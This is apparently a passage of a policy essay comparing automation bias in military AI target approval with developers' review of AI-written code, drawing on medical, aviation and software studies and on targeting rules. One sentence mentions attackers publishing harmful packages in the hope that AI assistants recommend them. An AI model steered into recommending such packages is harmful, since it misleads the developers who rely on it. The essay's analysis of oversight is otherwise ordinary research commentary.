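Developers can also often undo their mistakes. If the discount fix breaks the checkout, the shop can restore the previous version within minutes, so it is sensible to accept some code first and examine it later. Some software mistakes cannot be undone, such as a flaw that lets a thief copy customer data. A fatal strike can never be undone, and an officer who keeps this in mind should demand more evidence before approving one.

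### The cost of a check

People are more likely to defer to a machine when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. Sánchez uses the effort of checking to explain why AI seems to help doctors with some tasks more than others.

In breast screening, the software marks a suspicious spot that a doctor can inspect. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, AI-supported reading raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. In another trial, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, although the model alone scored 92%. Checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so the physicians may not have known when to accept the model's answer.

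Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, and the two trials differed in many other ways. If it is correct, reviewers should do better with a box the software drew around a truck than with a score for a person or a chatbot's ranking of a hundred targets. Code is somewhere in between, because the whole suggestion is on the screen but may take hours to understand.

A targeting officer may have weeks to assess one target and a minute to assess another. High workload, complex tasks and tight deadlines make automation bias more likely in medicine, according to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*. Developers have deadlines too, but they can usually leave a pull request until the next morning, while an officer may have to decide before a moving target gets away. Over-acceptance is therefore probably a bigger problem for moving targets than for code, and may be a smaller one for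 a building that staff have studied for a month.

### Training, colleagues and opponents

Armed forces can control their people's use of software more closely than most companies can. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that testing, doctrine and rigorous training could put them ahead of the commercial sector in managing the risks of AI. Kahn also warns that merely placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security.

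Good training sometimes teaches people not to override the machine. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps their hands off the control stick. The flight computer sets the angle more reliably than even an elite pilot, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The navy can be confident about this because everyone sees at once whether an aircraft has taken off safely. Officers who approve targets rarely get such clear feedback. Training can also teach the wrong habit, as it did when Patriot crews learned to trust a system that mistook friendly aircraft for missiles.

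Several reviewers should catch more mistakes than one, but only if they don't all miss the same ones. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) describes software that flags possible threats based on how people move, and that might flag a disabled civilian who walks differently or uses an assistive device. If the flag fits the reviewers' own idea of a threat, they will probably miss the mistake.

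Suppose three reviewers each catch 60% of wrong suggestions. If their judgements are independent, all three will miss 6.4% of them (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Now suppose that a quarter of the wrong suggestions fit everyone's assumptions, so nobody catches them, and that each reviewer independently catches 80% of the rest. Each still catches 60% overall, but all three now miss 25.6%, four times as many. Adding seven more reviewers would barely help. Reviewers may also check less carefully when they know that others will look at the same target.

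In targeting, the enemy can make mistakes harder to recognise. An enemy might build dummy launchers to waste missiles, or move real launchers in civilian trucks, which makes other civilian trucks look suspicious. Software developers also face some deception, such as when an attacker publishes a harmful package and hopes that an AI assistant will recommend it. But most faults in code are accidents, and they don't change their appearance when reviewers learn to spot them.

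An enemy adapts, so a system that did well in last month's tests may do badly now. Probasco and colleagues compare predicting an enemy's movements to predicting an opponent's next move in rock, paper, scissors, where some uncertainty always remains. Experienced officers expect deception, so they may be more suspicious, but they can't tell from suspicion alone which truck is carrying a harmless cargo such as milk.

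Finally, developers often have to repair the faulty code they accept, while the people in the farmhouse bear most of the harm from a wrongly approved strike. If the officer wrongly rejects a strike, a real launcher could go on to kill friendly troops. An unsure officer may therefore feel safer approving the strike, unless superiors or courts hold officers to account for wrong approvals.

### Doctors and pilots given wrong advice

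Researchers have tested how doctors and pilots respond to wrong advice. Like officers, both groups are trained professionals who know that a mistake can kill, so these tests can help show whether expertise and knowing the stakes might protect officers from over-acceptance.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which helped build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

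| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Expertise helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment did not include readings without suggestions, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with any benefit from correct advice. Sánchez adds that the system made far more mistakes than systems in clinical use and that no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. However, radiologists could be more likely to follow a wrong suggestion if the system made fewer mistakes.

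More recent trials used advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all taken 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

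Physicians with error-free advice chose the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice. The 76.1% figure includes three cases where the advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the errors could not have misled the rest. The training did not prevent the harm. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

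The way a model presents its advice may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, while others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 in one of three formats. When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with an explanation gave the same wrong answer in 25% to 31% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was correct. The rate was about 30% for those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses matched the model's wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases.

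This result is a warning for anyone who wants a chatbot to rank targets, since a ranked list might be expected to encourage people to consider alternatives. But the model got four to seven of the 20 cases wrong, depending on the format, and some of those cases may have been harder than others. A radiologist who gave the same wrong answer as the model may also have made the mistake independently.

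Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis in 55.8% of cases when they had seen its suggestion, and in 38.8% even when they had not.

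Much of the apparent over-acceptance was therefore probably not due to the machine. The difference of 17 percentage points could also be due to chance. The assistant seems to have helped overall, since doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, up from 62.3%. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

A similar comparison would be useful in targeting, because an officer who wrongly approves the truck after seeing the software's label might have made the same mistake from the drone video alone. To find out how much the software contributes, researchers would need to hide the label from some officers. Wrong advice may mislead people just as much when it comes from a person rather than software. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers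 attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

These trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are well behind current models. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice.

The trials also used written, recorded or simulated cases, so they test the effect of expertise better than the effect of high stakes. There is less evidence from the care of real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. Real consequences did not prevent over-acceptance there, but the clinicians rejected a much larger share of the mistakes than the radiologists did. The tasks were too different to tell whether the stakes made the clinicians more careful.

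*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real consultations, reports a more reassuring result. The researchers could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying its assessments. But the researchers did not plant wrong advice, so the trial does not show how often doctors would have accepted it.

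Experts can also miss what a machine fails to flag. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The sample was small and deliberately included many AI errors. But the result suggests that an officer whose software marks no civilians in the farmhouse could miss them too, even if that officer is good at rejecting false labels.

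Experience may not protect against omission errors. Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to them than inexperienced ones, according to Jovchevski and colleagues. Experience did help radiologists resist wrong suggestions, so it may protect more against commission errors than omission errors. The West Point cadets' lower error rate is compatible with this, because their task tested only commission errors.

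### Different systems, different mistakes

All of these comparisons face a serious objection. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that criticisms of one type of AI system do not automatically apply to another, even within the military. They compare face-recognition software, which may make more mistakes with some ethnic groups than others, to a system that transcribes and summarises intercepted Russian speech. The speech system raises little concern about how people look, but it could mistake a harmless local expression for a threat.

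This objection weakens any claim about "AI targeting" in general. A model that draws a box around a truck, a database that scores people and a chatbot that ranks targets produce different outputs, and reviewers need different evidence to check each one. Code assistants differ from all three, so a finding about beginners reading short Python functions may be no use for understanding an officer looking at a drone video.

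But the analogy can rest on how people behave when checking is tedious and the machine is usually right, even if the systems fail in different ways. Researchers have found automation bias with cockpit checklists, simulated AI suggestions and language models, which have little in common as software. Wood and colleagues themselves warn that systems that recommend targets can let people offload the decision about whom to kill, and that interface design can make this worse.

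The objection is a good reason to compare particular tasks instead of whole professions. Approving many boxes on a map resembles approving a coding agent's permission prompts, because each decision is quick and most suggestions may be fine. Checking a chatbot's ranking of targets is more like reviewing an agent's large pull request, because a proper check means repeating much of the work. Scoring a person has no close counterpart in coding, because the officer has nothing to inspect beyond the score.

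An experiment could test these comparisons by giving the same people both coding and targeting tasks, with the same share of planted errors and the same time limits. If people who missed faults in code also missed false targets, that would support a general habit of over-accepting machine suggestions. If the results depended mainly on how easy each suggestion was to check, the task would be a better guide to an officer's mistakes than developers' behavior.

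### How volume multiplies mistakes

A reviewer's catch rate is only one of the things that determine how many wrong suggestions get through:

wrong approvals = suggestions × error rate × share of errors missed.

Suppose 5% of suggestions are wrong. The table shows how many of them reviewers would approve at two different catch rates.

| Suggestions | Wrong suggestions | Approved at an 80% catch rate | Approved at a 60% catch rate |
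|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 50 | 100 |

An official said AI raised US capacity from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day. If suggestions rose that much with the same staff and hours, reviewers would have a fifth of the time for each. In a hypothetical case where 5% of suggestions are wrong and the catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, wrong approvals would rise tenfold, from 10 to 100 a day. To keep them at 10, reviewers would have to catch 96% of the errors, or the system's error rate would have to fall to 1% with the catch rate still at 80%.

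The number of wrongly approved targets can grow while the percentage stays the same. Suppose 5% of a system's suggestions are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of those and approve every correct suggestion. They would approve 10 wrong targets out of 1,000 suggestions and 50 out of 5,000. About 1% of approved targets would be wrong in both cases, so a headquarters that tracked only this percentage would miss the increase.

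The same arithmetic applies to a developer whose agent starts writing five times as much code. In both settings, though, the result depends on what people would have done without the software. If an army would have attacked 5,000 targets anyway, using poorer intelligence, a system with a 5% error rate could save lives. The calculation is most worrying when the software leads to attacks that would not otherwise have happened. The calculation also counts approved targets, some of which the army may never strike.

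### Too many lawful targets

The number of targets could be dangerous even if reviewers never made a mistake. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that decision support systems threaten the restraint that the law of war depends on. The law permits but does not require attacks on lawful targets, and armies leave many of them alone for moral or practical reasons, or because they cannot find and attack them all. A system that finds targets much faster removes part of that last limit.

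Suppose the truck really is a rocket launcher and striking it would kill one civilian nearby. A commander might lawfully decide that the military advantage justifies the harm. If software correctly identifies thousands of similar targets and the army strikes them all, thousands of civilians could die. Better review would not prevent this, because the reviewers would find no errors to correct.

The analogy with coding concerns only mistakes, so it does not cover this danger. Shereshevsky considers the danger a more profound risk than automation bias, but acknowledges that the argument is theoretical. The danger is most worrying when the two sides hate each other, because hatred weakens the moral and practical reasons for restraint.

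A longer list of targets does not by itself give an army more aircraft or missiles. If the army was already short of weapons, faster software might change which targets it attacks without changing how many. Armies can also cause immense destruction without decision support systems, as the bombing of cities in the Second World War showed. Shereshevsky leaves open whether states would cause much less destruction in today's urban wars without them.

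One proposed remedy is to tighten the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The law could presume that a strike assisted by these systems is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Lawyers would then have to define "high-value", and the defending side might hide more of its soldiers and weapons among civilians so that the rule protects them. A fixed threshold would leave commanders less room for interpretation, but enforcing it would require reliable counts of civilians killed in strikes.

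## What makes reviewers check before a failure?

Reviewers are less likely to accept wrong suggestions when they form their own view before seeing the machine's, and when its output is easy to verify. Neither effect is reliable, and most of the evidence comes from code review and laboratory tasks. There is much less evidence that naming a responsible person or training reviewers helps them catch more errors. The rules on targeting mostly require a human to be involved, with little detail about how much that person must know.

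### How much review AI-written code gets

Most pull requests from coding agents on GitHub have no record of human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 of them in fairly popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% had a recorded review that involved a person. Some developers probably read an agent's change and merge it without commenting, so the share that people review is higher than 16%.

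In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. But about 26% of human comments on the agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with 2% on human-written changes.

Reviewers also have more to read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks open-source AI projects and finds that, between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level on pull requests with traces of AI use and to 46% on the others. Over roughly the same period, regular contributors' output rose by a median of 183%. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level. Reviewers may therefore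 be working as hard as before but unable to keep up with the added code.

Many reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 43.9% would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Behaviour on GitHub partly fits this. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code.

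A label saying that AI wrote the code probably does not make people better at finding its faults. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 385 participants in which labelling a proposed revision as human or AI had no detectable effect on whether people accepted wrong revisions or rejected right ones. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) likewise reports that reviewers' ratings depended on the author's job title but not on whether the author had used AI.

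### AI reviewers as assistants

If people cannot keep up, another AI could read the code first and point out problems. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers and small programs containing 48 planted issues. Developers reviewed some programs alone, some with a review by ChatGPT, and some with a review that listed every planted issue and that they believed an AI had written.

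| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Review listing every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average issues reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Average time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

With ChatGPT's reviews, developers reported more minor issues but no more serious ones. "Serious" is relative here, because most of the planted issues concerned structure or documentation and did not make the program behave wrongly. Two outside developers still rated the planted issues as more severe than the extra ones ChatGPT reported. The differences in time and confidence could be due to chance.

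ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers working alone found about half. If developers given those reviews had searched as well as they did alone, and had found issues independently of ChatGPT, the two together would have found about 71% (1 − 0.50 × 0.58). They found about 50%. The developers mostly looked at the places ChatGPT had flagged and added few issues of their own. The estimate is rough because each condition had only 24 reviews, but the gap is large.

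AI reviewers also tend to comment on the wrong things. At Meta, *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) found that security made up 2% of AI comments and 19% of human ones, while best practices made up 31% and 7%. The comparison favors the humans, because their sample included only comments that had led to a change in the code. Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions and 56.5% of human ones. Developers may have been rejecting bad suggestions, good ones or both.

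Newer review agents are much better than the GPT-4 reviews in the controlled study. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,000 old code changes containing bugs that people had since confirmed. The best agent's top five comments identified 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for a model released about five months earlier. It found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after merging the change. Agents did much worse on a company's private code, where spotting a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project.

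An AI that finds almost two thirds of the bugs people miss is a valuable second reviewer. But if developers stop searching once they have the AI's list, the team will catch about as many bugs as the AI would alone, and they may not notice that their own review adds little.

### Committing to a judgement first

Tufano and colleagues advise developers to look at an automated review only after finishing their own. They did not test this order, but other researchers have tested similar ideas, called cognitive forcing, which means designing tools that make people think before they can accept an answer. For example, a tool might hide its recommendation until the user has recorded a judgement.

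*To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that forcing designs reduced over-reliance on AI significantly more than simple explanations did. They helped people who enjoy effortful thinking the most, though other people may need the help more. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of AI on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

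People can still abandon an answer after committing to it. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, young civilians identified aircraft before the AI advised them, and they still switched to its wrong answer about 18% of the time. Recording the first answer remains useful because a headquarters or a software company can then count how often the machine's advice led someone to change a correct judgement to a wrong one.

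Developers may not welcome the extra work of reviewing code before they see the AI's findings. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar that compared an AI that presented its findings up front with one that answered questions on demand. Developers generally preferred the findings up front, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. A company could require developers to review the code first only when it handles payments or passwords.

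In targeting, having analysts record their own judgment before they see the machine's suggestion works well for identifying objects on a screen. Software could hide the words "rocket launcher" until an analyst has recorded what the drone video shows. This works less well for a scored list of people, because a name's appearance on the list is already a recommendation. A headquarters could instead mix machine-suggested names with others that the machine had scored low, and ask analysts to assess them all from the intelligence without seeing any scores.

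### Explanations

Explanations often only make a machine's suggestions more persuasive, when they are meant to help reviewers judge whether the suggestions are sound. *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that explanations can increase acceptance of wrong recommendations. It also cites a set of five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch.

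By this standard, a good explanation makes mistakes quick to find. A paragraph on why the discount fix is correct may take as long to verify as the fix itself. Comparing a list of what the developer asked for with a list of what the agent changed is much faster.

Meta built a tool along these lines that infers what the developer wanted, summarises what the code does, and scores the mismatch from 0 to 100. Maddila and colleagues found that the score fell by 5.76 points more between versions when developers saw it than when they did not. The evidence is weak because developers chose whether to use the new interface and a second statistical test did not quite reach significance. The same tool scored the revised code, so developers may partly have been learning to lower the score without reducing the actual mismatch.

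In the Israeli experiments, participants were no longer reluctant to follow the machine when given more detail, but that does not show they caught more of its errors. For targeting, the most useful details may be ones that could count against a strike, such as the date of the newest image. An old date beside the entry for the school in Minab would have taken seconds to read and given the reviewer a specific reason to look again.

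### Smaller units

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was more complex. An obvious remedy is to give people less to review at a time.

Splitting a change does not necessarily help, though. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019), 28 developers and students reviewed about 100 changed lines with three planted faults. Half received the changes in one pull request, and half received them in two, each with a single purpose.

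| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 20 of 42 | 17 of 42 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Average review time | 14 min 13 s | 13 min 22 s |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. Splitting the change seems to have helped people avoid rejecting sound code, but not find what was wrong. The original change was small, though, so splitting a 2,000-line pull request might help more.

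A related approach is to rank the parts of a change by risk so that reviewers can start with the riskiest. In a test on 208 faulty changes, Meta's ranking tool placed one of its top five findings on a known defect in about 10% of cases, about three times as often as Meta's older AI reviewer. A reviewer who read only those five places would still usually miss the known defect.

The decisions given to reviewers can also be too small. People approve nearly all permission prompts, which are about as small as a decision can get, but reject a large share of an agent's plans. Maven's yellow boxes raise the same concern. A targeting team could split the question among several people rather than split the targets into still quicker clicks. One person would establish that the object is a truck, another whose truck it is, and another who lives in the farmhouse, each from different evidence.

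### Planted errors

A manager can measure reviewers' catch rate directly by planting known mistakes among real suggestions. If reviewers find 60 of 100 planted mistakes, the catch rate is 60%, give or take about 10 percentage points. With 25 planted mistakes, the margin is about 19 points, so a small team can roughly estimate its overall catch rate in a few weeks but can't learn much about each member's.

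Planting errors might also make people more careful, by giving them feedback they don't get when failures go unnoticed. In the earlier example, a developer who noticed only one error in five estimated the error rate at 1%, below the 1.7% at which a ten-minute check is worth doing. If the company planted faults in another 1% of changes and revealed each of them afterwards, the developer would see a rate of about 2%. This would change the developer's behaviour only if the company treated a missed planted fault as seriously as a real one.

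That argument is plausible, but the code review studies here did not test it. They used planted faults to measure people in experiments rather than to keep them alert at work. Reviewers might also learn what planted faults look like and search only for those. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by using real bugs from a project's past. A company could give its human reviewers the same test if they did not remember the changes.

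Armed forces could do the same with their own mistakes. They could take a target file as it stood before a strike that hit the wrong building, mix it with files for sound targets, give the set to officers to review, and count how many object to it. Officers who had read about the Minab strike would recognise its file, so less famous mistakes would make better tests. These tests belong in exercises, because a false target in a live queue could lead to a real strike.

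### Personal accountability

People may check more carefully if their name is on the decision. Some reviewers also want to know who is responsible. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one.

One of the few measurements from real work comes from Meta. Developers there could merge some of their AI-assisted changes without a colleague reviewing them first, if they attested that the changes were correct. Maddila and colleagues report that nobody had attributed a defect to any of these changes, but developers later reversed 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of standard changes.

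The reversal rate is more worrying than it looks, because the tool was supposed to offer this route only for changes that seemed safe. Teams volunteered for the trial, so it is hard to say what caused the difference. The absence of attributed defects is only weak evidence that there were none, since some may not have been found yet. At most, the trial suggests that an author's signature is not an obvious substitute for a second reader. It does not show whether a signature helps when a second reader still reviews the change.

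For targeting, *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) proposes that the Pentagon designate one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. This would make it harder for each person to assume that someone else had checked. But an officer with 20 seconds per target and no access to the raw intelligence cannot check properly, even if accountable. Officers who answer only for wrong strikes could also start rejecting sound targets.

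### Training on the system's known failures

General warnings about AI seem to offer little protection. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training that covered critical evaluation of AI output, and planted errors still misled many of them. Even people who know a system's limits can grow too comfortable with it. Kahn and colleagues quote an email from Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who missed motorway exits while testing the company's driver-assistance system in 2016 because he was absorbed in emails and calls. He acknowledged in it that this was "not a recommended use".

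Training may work better if it teaches people where a particular system fails. Yang and colleagues found that review agents were less effective on large, varied changes and on bugs that depend on distant parts of a program, and that they sometimes accepted misleading descriptions of a change. A developer who knows this can spend less time on a ten-line fix and more on a change that affects the whole checkout. An officer could learn that a detection model performs poorly in snow, or that a database often contains outdated information about buildings.

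Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users' understanding, along with regular reviews of an organisation's policies as its technology changes. The reviews matter because knowledge of failures goes out of date. The best review agent's score rose by 24 percentage points in about five months, and Maven went through dozens of changes after Minab. An officer who trained on last year's version could distrust a model on things it now does better, or trust it despite a fault introduced by a later change.

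### What the rules require of the human

An officer who clicks "accept" without opening the file satisfies a duty to have a human approve a strike. A duty to make that approval informed requires that the officer have the evidence, time and knowledge to judge the recommendation, and the authority to refuse it.

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the directive does not cover decision-support systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. They attribute the lack of attention to these systems to a mistaken assumption that they preserve human judgement because they do not themselves use force.

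US doctrine still requires staff who use targeting software to validate a target, and international humanitarian law requires attackers to take precautions to verify it. That legal duty comes closest to requiring informed approval, because clicking a button to approve a target does not verify it. But the law does not specify how much of the verification an officer may leave to software.

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States initiated, says that states should train the people who use or approve the use of military AI to understand its capabilities and limitations, partly to reduce automation bias. The clause covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems. But the declaration is not legally binding, and a state could satisfy the clause with a course that doesn't help its officers catch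 more mistakes.

A 2025 draft text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which means more than having a person present. However, the draft covers weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention, so it largely leaves out systems like Maven and Lavender, where a person approves the target.

In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) notes that China's account said more broadly that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Requiring humans to be "involved" is about the weakest rule possible, and the reviewers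 who reportedly checked only that a target was a man would have satisfied it. "Control" sounds stronger, but neither government explained what a person would have to know or do.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to require operators to carefully review each AI-generated target at each stage, and to require the system to keep readable logs of its reasoning. The word "carefully" would be hard to enforce by itself. A rule could instead require records of whether the reviewer opened the evidence, how long the review took, and what share of planted errors the unit catches.

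The rules of software projects have a similar gap. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of those policies, 74% required human involvement, but a contributor might meet that requirement just by pressing the merge button.

### The cost of more checking

More checking takes time and can lead people to reject good advice. In a hypothetical case, stricter review raises the catch rate from 60% to 80% but also raises under-acceptance from 2% to 8%.

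| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Wrong approvals avoided | Extra right suggestions rejected | Rejections per wrong approval avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 57 | about 6 |
| 1% | 2 | about 59 | about 30 |

As the system becomes more accurate, reviewers must reject more good suggestions to avoid each mistake. For a code assistant that rarely errs, strict review of every minor change could easily be a waste. In targeting, delaying 30 strikes to avoid killing one family may be justified, particularly if rejection only means taking another look, but it may not be if the 30 targets are missiles about to hit a city.

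Some rejections of machine suggestions bring no benefit. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 125 students and professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four security flaws. They then told participants that a human had written one of the fixes, when AI had written both. Most ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human fix, and a few admitted that they were biased against AI. A remedy that only makes people suspicious of machines will produce more such rejections. Good remedies help people tell right suggestions from wrong ones, as splitting the pull request did when it reduced false alarms.

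The objection about speed is strongest when delay is dangerous. The Patriot crew had about a minute, and no officer can compare three sources of intelligence while a missile is approaching. In such cases the checking has to happen earlier, when engineers set the software's criteria and crews practise telling false alarms from real ones. For a building on a list of planned targets, staff may have months, and a careful check need not delay the strike.

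Armies could also use some of the labour that AI saves to check targeting decisions. At the army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, checking each one for ten minutes would take about 167 people. That is about eight times the size of the 20-person Maven cell, but less than a tenth the size of the comparable cell in 2003.
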